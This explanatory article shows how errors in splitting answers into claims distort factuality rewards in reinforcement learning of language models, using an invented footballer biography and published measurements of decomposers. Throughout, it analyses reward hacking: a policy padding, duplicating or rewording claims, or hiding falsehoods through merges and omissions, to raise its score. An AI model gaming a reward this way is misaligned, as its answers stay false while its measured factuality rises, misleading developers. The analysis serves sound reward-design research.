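# How Errors in Splitting Text into Claims Can Be Exploited in Factuality Reinforcement Learning

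## How a claim-based factuality reward is computed

Large language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which researchers call hallucination. One way to reduce it is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Scoring is easy in mathematics and programming because a program can compare the result with a known solution or run the code. A long answer about a person or a historical event has no known solution to compare with, and it may contain dozens of separate statements, some true and some false.

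Developers score a long answer by having one component split it into short claims and a second check each claim against evidence such as web search results. A formula then turns the counts of supported and unsupported claims into a reward. Even when every check is right, the splitting component can drop a statement, join two, break one up, list one twice or change its meaning, and any of these errors can change the reward. A model in training could then learn to write in ways that cause favourable errors, which would raise its reward without making it more truthful.

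The policy is the model being trained. The decomposer, usually another language model working from a written prompt, splits the policy's answers into a list of claims, and the verifier labels each claim as supported or not supported. A claim is one item on the decomposer's list, whereas a proposition is one thing the answer asserts, as a careful reader would count it. Ideally, each proposition has exactly one matching claim, but a claim can match several propositions, part of one, or none.

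### A worked example

Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography of Joren Halvik, an invented Norwegian footballer, and the policy writes this:

> Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper from Bergen. He was born in 1971 and stood 1.93 metres tall. He played for Fjordby and captained Norway. He won two league titles and a player-of-the-year award. He coached in Denmark and wrote a memoir.

The answer asserts ten propositions, two in each sentence. Six are true. The other four are false because Halvik never captained Norway, won a league title, won a player-of-the-year award, or wrote a memoir. An error-free decomposer returns ten claims, and an error-free verifier labels them as follows.

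| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper. | Supported |
| 2 | Joren Halvik came from Bergen. | Supported |
| 3 | Joren Halvik was born in 1971. | Supported |
| 4 | Joren Halvik stood 1.93 metres tall. | Supported |
| 5 | Joren Halvik played for Fjordby. | Supported |
| 6 | Joren Halvik captained Norway. | Not supported |
| 7 | Joren Halvik won two league titles. | Not supported |
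| 8 | Joren Halvik won a player-of-the-year award. | Not supported |
| 9 | Joren Halvik coached in Denmark. | Supported |
| 10 | Joren Halvik wrote a memoir. | Not supported |

The factual precision of the answer is S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims on the list. Here S is 6 and T is 10, so the factual precision is 0.60.

Real verifiers work one claim at a time. In VeriScore, a metric that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, introduced, the claim itself serves as a Google query, and a language model reads up to ten results before it gives a verdict. Checking claims separately rests on an assumption that Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed to be unsafe, namely that true claims always add up to a true text. (A biography can mix the lives of two people with the same name and still pass every check.)

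"Not supported" is also a weaker verdict than "false". Human annotators judged 320 claims for Song and colleagues and found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. The search results were inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. In the Halvik example, the verdicts match the truth, so any change in the score must come from the list of claims.

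### Three ways of extracting claims

The rewards in use today are based on metrics that researchers published in 2023 and 2024 to compare finished models. The earliest of these, *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), evaluates text in units smaller than a sentence. In biographies by ChatGPT, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so one label per sentence would have hidden much of the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

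The unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. A program cuts the answer into sentences and sends each one, without the surrounding sentences, to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which splits it into facts. The prompt includes biography sentences already split this way as examples. One of them describes a music producer and engineer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. It is split into ten facts that cover everything in the sentence, including that he is a producer, that he has worked with Willie Nelson, and that Willie Nelson is an artist.

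FActScore is then the share of facts that a chosen source supports. The original experiments used Wikipedia as the source. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact has equal weight, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. The equal weighting matters most for a reward, because it means Halvik's height counts as much as his captaincy of Norway.

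FActScore reads each sentence alone, so its list for the Halvik biography would contain items like "He played for Fjordby". This item is harmless when the verifier consults only Halvik's own Wikipedia page, but it is useless as a search query because it doesn't identify "he". SAFE, a metric that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, relies on Google Search and so has to repair such items. According to Song and colleagues, it keeps FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and then calls a language model twice more for each claim. One call replaces vague references, turning "He" into "Joren Halvik". This is called decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand and check it on its own. The other call decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check, and SAFE drops it if not. The extra calls are slow. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process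 100 claims with GPT-4 when they ran the calls one after another. They also found that the relevance check discards some claims it should keep.

Unlike FActScore and SAFE, VeriScore assumes that much of what a model writes cannot be checked, so it lists only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place or identity it needs. VeriScore lists no claims from opinions, advice, hypotheticals or personal stories. If an answer about plant pigments compared one of them to a superhero's cape, FActScore and SAFE would list the comparison as a claim, no source would support it, and the answer's precision would fall. In tests on model-written text, Song and colleagues obtained about two claims per sentence from biographies and 0.03 from short stories.

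The VeriScore decomposer also uses context. It processes the answer one sentence at a time, along with up to three preceding sentences, one following sentence, and the question if there is one. It can therefore replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step.

VeriScore's claims can also be longer. Song and colleagues compared 200 FActScore claims with 200 that GPT-4 extracted, using their prompt, from answers to everyday "explain it to me" questions. The FActScore claims averaged seven words and the GPT-4 claims twelve, though some of that gap reflects the subject matter. Length matters because a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. In their example, the statement that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California is one claim with three parts, so a wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported. If the founding, the year and the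 place were separate claims, the same mistake would leave at least one of them supported. Atomicity is how finely a claim list divides its content, and both metrics control it only through a prompt with examples.

These procedures are still in use, with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run on GPT-5, as its main metric.

### From counts to a reward

Factual precision is the simplest score that can be computed from S and T, but it doesn't measure how much information an answer contains. If the policy had written only "Joren Halvik was a goalkeeper", its precision would be 1.00. Min and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested reporting the number of facts alongside the score.

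A common remedy is F1@K, which VeriScore takes over from SAFE. It sets a target K for the number of supported claims in a complete answer and defines recall as S/K, capped at 1. The score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0.

As long as S does not exceed K, this reduces to 2S/(T + K). Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across the answers of all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies. With that K, the Halvik biography scores 12/36, or 0.33, and the one-sentence answer scores 2/27, or 0.07, so brevity is no longer rewarded. However, K depends on which models are compared. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that a different pool of models could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

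Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did without K. Their paper, from Meta and the University of Washington, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and gives the reward to which most of the later evidence on training relates:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·J

J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The developers choose the weights λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 regardless of its content.

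The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that the term therefore equals precision multiplied by T/(T + 1), so of two answers with the same positive precision, the one with more claims scores higher. The Halvik biography gets 6/11, or 0.545, while an answer with twice as many claims and the same precision (12 of 20 supported) gets 0.571. The one-sentence answer gets 0.5, even though its precision is perfect.

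The second term rewards detail, at a diminishing rate. With λ at 0.01 and natural logarithms, Halvik's six supported claims add about 0.02 to the reward, and with λ at 0.1 they add about 0.19. The third term keeps answers helpful and on the subject. The judge is the untrained starting model, which generates its own answer and then selects the better of the two. For their main model, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. At those settings, a favourable judgement adds 0.1 to the reward, about as much as turning one unsupported claim in a list of ten into a supported one, which adds 1/11, or 0.09.

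The reward has to be computed thousands of times during training. The original VeriScore code took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by sending all the sentences of an answer to a pool of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct models in parallel, then doing the same with the resulting claims. The same model therefore serves as decomposer and verifier. It reads only the final answer, so the reasoning that the policy writes beforehand is not directly rewarded. To evaluate the trained policy, Chen and colleagues instead used the smaller extractor and verifier that Song and colleagues had trained for VeriScore.

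Other designs combine the counts differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds recall and precision against a checklist of facts to a term that penalises untrue claims beyond the checklist. FLAME, a 2024 method that Amatya and colleagues also re-examined, ranks answers by plain S/T and then trains on the rankings, with the ranked answers fixed throughout training. With an online reward like that of Chen and colleagues, the policy keeps producing new answers and the decomposer keeps scoring them, so a change in how the policy writes affects the rewards it learns from next.

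### How scores change the policy

Most of this work trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward function scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the group's average. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. As *SVoT* (2026) explains, this comparison within the group replaces a second network that older methods train to predict how good an answer should be.

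Chen and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt. Suppose the Halvik biography is compared with three others, using only the first term of the reward. The biography has 6 supported claims out of 10 and scores 0.545. The others have 7 of 10, 5 of 10 and 4 of 8, and score 0.636, 0.455 and 0.444. Subtracting the mean score of 0.520 gives advantages of +0.025 for the Halvik biography and +0.116, −0.066 and −0.076 for the others. Training therefore makes the Halvik biography slightly more likely, although four of its ten propositions are false. If each of the other three had scored 0.636, its advantage would have been −0.068 and training would have made it less likely.

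The advantage applies to the whole answer, so every word in the Halvik biography receives the same +0.025, and the invented memoir is reinforced as much as the correct birth year. Training needs many prompts and groups to separate the habits that tend to raise the score from those that merely appeared alongside them.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which would turn the example's +0.116 into roughly +1.5. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that GRPO's formula is biased and can lead to increasingly long wrong answers, and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to prompts whose answers all score nearly alike, because it magnifies small gaps. Chen and colleagues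 follow the corrected version and use the plain difference from the mean, so small gaps in reward produce small advantages.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its measured reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. The term doesn't imply intention, because training makes an answer that outscores its group more likely, whatever the reason for its higher score. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article. Its answers would be accurate and detailed but useless. They added the judge's term to the reward because simpler rewards had led to hacking in their own runs.

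The recited article does not exploit a mistake in the pipeline, because every claim on its list is true and the list is complete. Errors in decomposition would give the policy another way to raise its reward. The reward is meant to track propositions, but S and T count claims. If the policy can reword the same ten propositions about Halvik so that they produce a different list of claims, it can earn a different reward without changing how many of the propositions are true.

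## How decomposition errors change the reward when every verdict is correct

Suppose the verifier labels a claim as supported exactly when the claim is true. The reward can still be wrong, because the verifier checks only the claims that the decomposer lists. If the decomposer leaves the false claim about the memoir out of the Halvik list, the verifier accepts six of nine claims instead of six of ten, and precision rises from 0.60 to 0.67 even though the biography still contains four falsehoods.

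### Precision as a weighted average

Call the number of claims that a proposition yields its weight. On an error-free list every weight is 1. On any other list, as long as each claim matches a single proposition, factual precision is a weighted average:

S/T = (total weight of the true propositions) / (total weight of all the propositions)

Omitting a proposition sets its weight to zero, and duplicating it raises its weight to two or more. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore credits near-identical claims separately, so duplicates do count in practice.

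What matters is whether true and false propositions get different weights. If the decomposer listed all ten Halvik propositions twice, S/T would be 12/20, which is still 0.60. In general, write w for a proposition's weight and t for its truth (1 if true, 0 if false). Then the error in precision is

S/T − (share of propositions that are true) = cov(w, t) / mean(w)

where cov(w, t) is the covariance of weight and truth across the answer's propositions. It is positive when true propositions yield more claims than false ones. A decomposer that dropped claims at random would therefore do no harm on average. Removing one random claim from the Halvik list gives 5/9 with probability 0.6 and 6/9 with probability 0.4, which averages to exactly 0.60. So a decomposer's overall omission rate can't tell a developer whether its rewards are too high. For that, the developer needs separate rates for true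 and false propositions.

Merges, splits and rewording errors also change what the verifier judges. Merging a true proposition with a false one produces one unsupported claim, so the true proposition earns no reward. Splitting a false proposition can earn reward, because some of its parts may be true. A rewording error replaces the proposition with a different statement, and a correct verdict on that statement may be irrelevant to the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives a hypothetical sentence that describes a man named Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If the extracted claim is only "Miller has been described as an architect", a web page about a building architect named John Miller would support it.

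A decomposer can even list a claim that the answer never made. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Its example of a bad list for this sentence includes the claim that Babbage was an engineer. That claim is true, so a perfect verifier would accept it and the answer would get credit for it.

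### The errors in the Halvik biography

The table applies one error at a time to the ten propositions about Halvik. Every verdict is correct.

| What the decomposer does | S | T | S/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists each proposition once | 6 | 10 | 0.600 |
| Omits the memoir (false) | 6 | 9 | 0.667 |
| Lists four true propositions twice | 10 | 14 | 0.714 |
| Merges the league titles with the award (both false) | 6 | 9 | 0.667 |
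| Merges playing for Fjordby (true) with captaining Norway (false) | 5 | 9 | 0.556 |
| Splits captaining Norway into two true parts and one false part | 8 | 12 | 0.667 |
| Rewords the league titles into a true claim | 7 | 10 | 0.700 |

The decomposer might split the text into "Joren Halvik was a footballer", "Norway has a national football team" and "Joren Halvik captained that team". It might reword "won two league titles" as "competed for league titles".

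Merging the two falsehoods raises precision exactly as much as omitting one of them, but the merged list still contains everything the biography asserts, so a developer who checked only for missing content would find nothing wrong. The other merge lowers precision, so a decomposer that tends to merge claims could raise or lower the reward, depending on which propositions it joins.

### Adding a true claim or hiding a false one

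The policy can gain from the decomposer in two basic ways: the list can gain a true claim or lose a false one. Some algebra shows which is worth more. With P for precision, one more true claim changes it by

(S + 1)/(T + 1) − S/T = (1 − P)/(T + 1)

and one omitted false claim changes it by

S/(T − 1) − S/T = P/(T − 1).

For the Halvik biography, adding a true claim raises the score by 0.036, and hiding a false one raises it by nearly twice as much, 0.067. When only 2 of 10 claims are supported, adding a true claim raises the score more, by 0.073 compared with 0.022. When 9 of 10 are supported, adding a true claim raises it by only 0.009, while hiding the false one raises it by 0.100. The two gains are equal when P = (T − 1)/(2T), which is 0.45 for a list of ten and approaches one half as lists get longer.

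An ordinary model can fall on either side of that line, depending on the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues scored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any factuality training, its biographies averaged about 28 claims with a precision of 0.35, and its answers to general fact-seeking instructions averaged about 29 claims with a precision of 0.62. For a biography with those averages, adding a true claim raises precision by about 0.023, and hiding a false one raises it by about 0.013. For a general answer, adding a true claim raises precision by about 0.013, and hiding a false one by about 0.022. The model would therefore gain more from padding in biographies and more from hiding false claims in general answers. If training made its biographies more accurate, hiding would eventually raise precision more there too.

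The formula gives the same reward for an extra true claim that reports something new about Halvik as for a worthless one that repeats his birth year or notes that he played football.

Turning a false proposition into a true claim is the most valuable single change. It adds 1/T to the reward, or 0.10 for Halvik, because S rises by one while T stays the same. Omitting the proposition adds the same amount only if it was the only false claim on the list, and less otherwise.

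### Other reward formulas

Few developers train on plain S/T, and the same errors affect the other formulas differently. The table below uses the natural logarithm with a weight of 0.1, and K = 26 for F1@K. The last column shows an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every listed claim is supported and 0 otherwise.

| What the decomposer does | S/(T + 1) | 0.1·log(1 + S) | F1@26 | All-or-nothing |
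|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists each proposition once | 0.545 | 0.195 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Omits one false proposition, or merges two | 0.600 | 0.195 | 0.343 | 0 |
| Lists four true propositions twice | 0.667 | 0.240 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Merges a true proposition with a false one | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.286 | 0 |
| Splits a false proposition into two true parts and one false part | 0.615 | 0.220 | 0.421 | 0 |
| Rewords a false proposition into a true claim | 0.636 | 0.208 | 0.389 | 0 |
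| Omits all four false propositions | 0.857 | 0.195 | 0.375 | 1 |

The main term in the reward of Chen and colleagues, S/(T + 1), behaves much like precision. When exactly half the claims are supported, hiding a false claim raises the term as much as adding a true one. When more than half are supported, hiding a false claim raises it more. Unlike precision, the term also rises when the decomposer lists every proposition twice.

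The logarithmic term depends only on S, so omitting a falsehood leaves it unchanged. With a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.013 for a seventh supported claim about Halvik. Together with the main term, an extra true claim then adds 0.051, close to the 0.055 gained by omitting a falsehood. Decomposition errors can't affect the judge's term, which doesn't use the claim list, but they can outweigh it. A favourable judgement adds 0.1 in the main model of Chen and colleagues, while listing four true propositions twice adds 0.121.

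F1@K rewards padding far more than hiding. Leaving all four falsehoods about Halvik out of the claim list raises the score by only 0.042, while listing four true propositions twice raises it by 0.167. As long as S is below K, adding a true claim raises the score by (2 − F)/(T + K + 1) and hiding a false one raises it by F/(T + K − 1), where F is the current score. The gain from adding a true claim is larger at every level of precision. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise any further and only precision can raise the score, so the trade-off becomes the one described earlier for S/T.

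K therefore determines how long padding keeps its advantage. FactAlign, a 2024 training method that Amatya and colleagues re-examined, labels an answer as desirable if its F1@100 exceeds the model's average. With K at 100, a seventh supported claim about Halvik adds 0.017 and a hidden falsehood adds 0.001. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims, which can't exceed the median number of all claims, so an answer tends to reach the cap sooner. Chen and colleagues objected to using K at all, calling it a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many facts a complete answer could contain.

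Some rewards give claims different values before averaging them. *FARCA* (2026) scores the facts in a model's written reasoning, adjusts each score for reliability, and divides the total by the number of facts. It adds this average to separate rewards for correct format and a correct final answer. The adjustment changes how much each fact contributes, but the total is still divided by the number of facts listed, so a fact that the decomposer lists twice counts twice.

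The all-or-nothing reward depends only on whether any claim on the list is false. Padding, duplication and merging leave it at zero as long as one falsehood remains. Splitting a falsehood doesn't help either, because at least one of the parts must be false. The reward is vulnerable when there is only one falsehood, because leaving it off the list earns the full reward. Suppose the policy had invented only the memoir, so that six of seven propositions were true. Leaving the memoir off the list would raise precision from 0.857 to 1, but the all-or-nothing reward would rise from 0 to 1.

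The protection thus depends on how many falsehoods an answer contains. If the decomposer missed each falsehood independently with probability 0.1, an answer with one falsehood would get full reward 10% of the time, and an answer with four would get it 0.01% of the time. A wholly true answer can also lose its entire reward if the decomposer adds a single false claim that isn't in the answer.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the reward above, do not use a claim list in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their verifier checks the whole answer against retrieved documents and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. With no decomposer, a missed falsehood is always the verifier's mistake. Their test is also more lenient than the one in the last column of the table, since a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict does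 not lower the reward.

They also tried an intermediate design, using a cut-off of 0.5 to make a VeriScore reward binary. If a developer applied such a cut-off to precision, decomposition errors would change the reward only for answers near the cut-off. An answer with 5 of 11 claims supported would score 0, but if the decomposer omitted two of the false claims, 5 of 9 would be supported and the answer would score 1. The same omissions would not change the reward for the Halvik biography, whose precision is already above 0.5.

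### Separating decomposition errors from verification errors

Real verifiers do make mistakes, so a developer who finds a wrong reward needs to know which component caused it. Imagine an agreed reference list for the answer, with correct verdicts on every claim. The reward computed from it is the one that the answer deserves. The total error then has two parts:

total error = decomposition error + verification error

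decomposition error = (extracted list, correct verdicts) − (reference list, correct verdicts)

verification error = (extracted list, actual verdicts) − (extracted list, correct verdicts)

Each bracket stands for the reward computed from the list and verdicts inside it. The reward for the extracted list with correct verdicts is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the equation holds for any reward formula.

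Suppose the decomposer omits the claim about Halvik's memoir, and the verifier rejects the true claim about his height because it finds no page that gives it. The reward is then 5/9, or 0.556, when it should be 0.600. The total error of −0.044 combines a decomposition error of +0.067 and a verification error of −0.111. These partly cancel, so comparing only the final scores would underestimate both.

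The two parts are not independent, though, because rejecting the height lowers the reward by 1/9 on the shortened list but would have lowered it by 1/10 on the full reference list. If the developer applied the verifier's mistake first, to the reference list, the same total would divide into −0.100 for verification and +0.056 for decomposition. The calculation above starts with decomposition because this section is about what a wrong list does when every verdict is correct.

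The list of claims can also change which mistakes the verifier makes. For example, a correct verdict rejects the merged claim that Halvik played for Fjordby and captained Norway, which lowers precision to 0.556. A verifier that found evidence only for the Fjordby part might accept the whole claim, which would raise precision to 0.667. Whether the merge hurts or helps the policy therefore depends on the verifier, so a developer can't measure the decomposer and the verifier separately and add up the results.

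Work on fact-checking supports the idea that verifiers are sensitive to the form of the claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes earlier research that used reinforcement learning to train a decomposer to split text in the way that made a verifier most confident. The best level of atomicity depended on the verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) argues that nobody can model a verifier's preferred atomicity directly, and takes a similar approach. It rewards the decomposer partly for claims that lead the verifier to the right verdict on the original sentence. According to *CREDENCE*, this raised macro-F1, a measure of fact-checking accuracy, by up to 6.24 points. The gain from training the decomposer suggests that verification errors depend on the list of claims.

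### Why there is no single reference list

The identity assumes a reference list, but several lists can be equally correct. Metropolitansky and Larson ask that the source text entail every claim, that the claims cover everything in the text that can be checked, and that each claim keep the context it needs. They leave atomicity out of their standard because it "lacks a clear endpoint". Their example is the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". A decomposer can leave it whole or make one claim for each state. It can also extract the claims that some state has banned plastic bags, that California has banned something, and that California exists.

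Suppose that California had such a ban and New York did not. The whole sentence scores 0 out of 1, the two state claims score 1 out of 2, and those two plus the three further claims score 4 out of 5. All three lists meet Metropolitansky and Larson's conditions and every verdict is correct, yet precision ranges from 0 to 0.8. Whether the longest list contains a splitting error depends only on which list the developer chose as the reference.

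An all-or-nothing reward doesn't have this problem. If the text contains a falsehood, any complete and faithful list of its claims will include at least one false claim, however finely the decomposer divides the text. All three lists about plastic bags would score 0.

Wanner and colleagues turned to philosophy for a principled point at which to stop splitting. Following Bertrand Russell's view that the simplest facts give a property of one thing or a relation between things, they wrote example decompositions in which each claim gives either a property of one thing or a relation between two. They then ran seven decomposition methods on the same biographies, written by twelve language models. Their own method produced an average of 43.5 claims per biography, and the coarsest produced 20.2. Even their method did not reach the smallest units. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, none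 of the methods separated the day, month and year.

The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% across the decomposition methods. These differences include verification errors, because the verifier was an imperfect language model. Six methods gave GPT-4's biographies a higher score than ChatGPT's, but a method that builds claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence reversed the ranking, with ChatGPT at 36.8% and GPT-4 at 35.6%.

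The coarsest and finest methods, however, both averaged 33.0%. Two decomposers with similar precision can still produce different rewards when the reward counts claims. If a finer decomposer split each Halvik claim into two with the same verdict, precision would stay at 0.60, but F1@26 would rise from 0.333 to 0.522. A developer who switches decomposers would therefore have to recompute K.

The examples in a decomposer's prompt strongly influence how it splits text into claims. Wanner and colleagues found that two methods with the same examples but different instructions produced similar lists of claims, whereas new examples changed the lists a great deal. The lists also vary between runs with the same prompt. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers got an identical list both times.

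Training doesn't need a perfect convention for splitting text into claims, because it compares answers to the same prompt with one another. But the same content must earn the same reward however the policy words it. A rule of one claim per sentence would break this requirement. The Halvik biography has five sentences, and only the first two are wholly true, so it would score 2 out of 5. If the policy put Fjordby and the coaching job in one sentence and the captaincy and the memoir in another, the same ten propositions would score 3 out of 5. A developer can detect this kind of error by rewording an answer and scoring it again, without deciding which list of claims is right.

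## What decomposers get wrong, and how often

The errors in the Halvik biography are hypothetical, but researchers have found the same kinds in claim lists from real decomposers and have counted some of them. In the largest count, Metropolitansky and Larson compared four decomposers on the same text. VeriScore, which Chen and colleagues used to compute their reward, left out far more checkable content than the other three.

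### Examples from real claim lists

A decomposer's list of claims can omit a proposition even when it includes all of the proposition's words. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, an answer stated that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. The decomposer listed "Music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals" and "Dopamine is a brain chemical", but no claim connected music with dopamine. If the answer had named a brain chemical that music does not affect, both claims would still have been true, and a reward based on them would not have penalized the mistake.

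Other claims are unfaithful, meaning the answer doesn't support them. An answer about the Eiffel Tower reported that some critics thought the tower clashed with the architecture of Paris. The decomposer's version placed these critics at the 1889 World's Fair, but the answer did not.

Over-splitting can produce more claims while losing the main point. One answer explained that gene therapy treats genetic diseases by delivering corrected genes to the affected cells. The decomposer produced six claims about gene therapy, including that it is a field of medicine and that it is promising, but none connected treating genetic diseases with delivering corrected genes.

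In an example of under-splitting from Wanner and colleagues, a sentence stated that the mathematician John Nash earned his bachelor's and master's degrees in 1948. All but one of the methods they compared produced claims that combined the two degrees. If Nash had earned only one of them that year, a strict verifier would reject a combined claim, but a lenient one might accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* describes such leniency as a recurring pattern in its error analysis, where a verifier accepted a statement with several parts on evidence for only some of them.

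A claim can also lose the context that gave it its meaning. One answer about how the Pulitzer Prize had changed since 1917 included feature writing among the new categories. The extracted claim described feature writing as "a new category" without mentioning 1917, so a reader would think it was added recently.

Amatya and colleagues found that some extracted claims were duplicates and others were not claims. From a biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore extracted both that she "was a community leader" and that she "was an community leader", and counted each as supported. From a list of the singer Mindy Smith's releases, it extracted bare song titles such as "Come to Jesus" and marked those as supported too, although a title alone is not a claim.

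### Early measurements

The first comparisons with human work were fairly reassuring. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT with human annotators on 277 sentences worth checking. ChatGPT produced the same number of claims as the annotators for 211 sentences, more for 48 and fewer for 18. Where the numbers matched, the wording was also close, with a word overlap of 0.88. That figure excludes the other 66 sentences, which are the most likely to contain splits, merges and omissions.

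Kamoi and colleagues, who built the WiCE dataset of Wikipedia statements in 2023, also had annotators check their decomposer's output. According to Wanner and colleagues, the instructions included a claim that could have been split further and told the annotators to ignore the problem. This check therefore can't measure under-splitting. The WiCE method was the coarsest of the seven methods in the comparison described earlier.

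Wanner and colleagues showed that FActScore varies with the decomposer. They also tested whether each claim was faithful by asking a language model whether the original sentence supported it. The WiCE method produced about 0.2 unfaithful claims per biography, and their own method, which splits text much more finely, produced 1.2. The method that relied on grammatical analysis produced about four per biography, or 14% of its claims. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

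They then recalculated FActScore without the unfaithful claims. The score rose in 80 of 84 combinations of decomposer and biography-writing model, and it never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. In these biographies, claims that the decomposer made up were usually unsupported and lowered the score. A policy would have gained nothing from them on average, although an individual made-up claim can still be true.

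### The largest comparison of decomposers

Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft Research, used 396 Microsoft Copilot answers to questions on a wide range of topics. Three annotators labelled the 6,490 sentences by whether they contained a verifiable factual claim. Two annotators independently labelled each answer, except in a small practice set. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.86 on the 82% of sentences where both annotators felt confident.

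Metropolitansky and Larson then ran four decomposers on the answers, all using GPT-4o: VeriScore, SAFE, DnD and Claimify. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. Claimify, their own method, first removes unverifiable content and resolves ambiguities. The four produced 73,681 claims in total. Only 452 of these exactly repeated another claim that the same method had extracted from the same sentence, but this count would miss repeats from different sentences and near-duplicates like the two claims about Beavers.

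The table gives the main results, with the exact repeats removed.

| | VeriScore | SAFE | DnD | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 7,475 | 24,185 | 29,036 | 12,533 |
| Invalid claims, such as fragments and questions | 0.03% | 2.25% | 0.77% | 0.55% |
| Claims that the answer entails | 99.2% | 96.6% | 89.1% | 99.0% |
| Factual sentences that yield at least one claim | 67.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 93.9% |
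| Verifiable elements that the claims cover | 56.1% | 87.4% | 92.2% | 87.6% |
| Unverifiable elements that the claims leave out | 96.9% | 26.2% | 19.5% | 88.8% |
| Claims that pass the context test, Google | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| Claims that pass the context test, Bing | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 80.5% |

DnD extracted almost four times as many claims as VeriScore from the same answers with the same language model.

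#### Entailment

A claim is faithful if the answer entails it, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the answer is true. GPT-4o judged each claim against its source sentence, the surrounding text and the question. It found about one in nine DnD claims unfaithful, compared with fewer than one in a hundred VeriScore claims. Most often, the decomposer had added outside knowledge or made an inference that the answer didn't justify.

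The low rates may be underestimates. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand and disagreed with GPT-4o on five. In three of these, GPT-4o had accepted an unfaithful claim, including the one about the critics at the World's Fair. Three in 80 is nearly 4%, well above the 0.8% of VeriScore claims that failed the test. The sample is too small to correct the rates for each method, but it suggests that differences of a fraction of a percentage point mean little.

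#### Coverage

A decomposer may list one claim from a sentence and miss the rest. To measure this, Metropolitansky and Larson had GPT-4o divide each sentence into elements, which are pieces of information similar to the propositions in the Halvik biography. GPT-4o labelled each element as verifiable or unverifiable, then checked whether the decomposer's claims covered it. A description of an American flag as "iconic", with 50 stars and 13 stripes, has two verifiable elements and one unverifiable element. A good list of claims would include the two numbers and leave out the opinion.

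VeriScore missed almost 44% of the verifiable elements and extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that annotators marked as factual. SAFE and DnD missed far fewer, but they also extracted most of the unverifiable elements. Searches are unlikely to support opinions and vague generalities, so extracting them would tend to lower an answer's precision. Claimify did well both at capturing verifiable elements and at leaving out unverifiable ones.

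Some of VeriScore's omissions are deliberate, because it is prompted to extract claims about specific events and states, whereas the annotators were looking for anything specific enough to check. Chen and colleagues also ran VeriScore on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct during training, and that model might omit more or less than GPT-4o. Errors in the test can't explain much of the gap. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 806 coverage labels by hand, they disagreed with only 25, and in 24 of those GPT-4o had marked an element as covered when it was missing from the list. The real omission rates are therefore probably a little higher than the measured ones.

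The comparison favours Claimify in one respect, because the coverage tests excluded sentences that Claimify had set aside as ambiguous and so didn't penalise it for omitting them. The element test also covered only the 81% of sentences on which GPT-4o's labels agreed with the annotators'.

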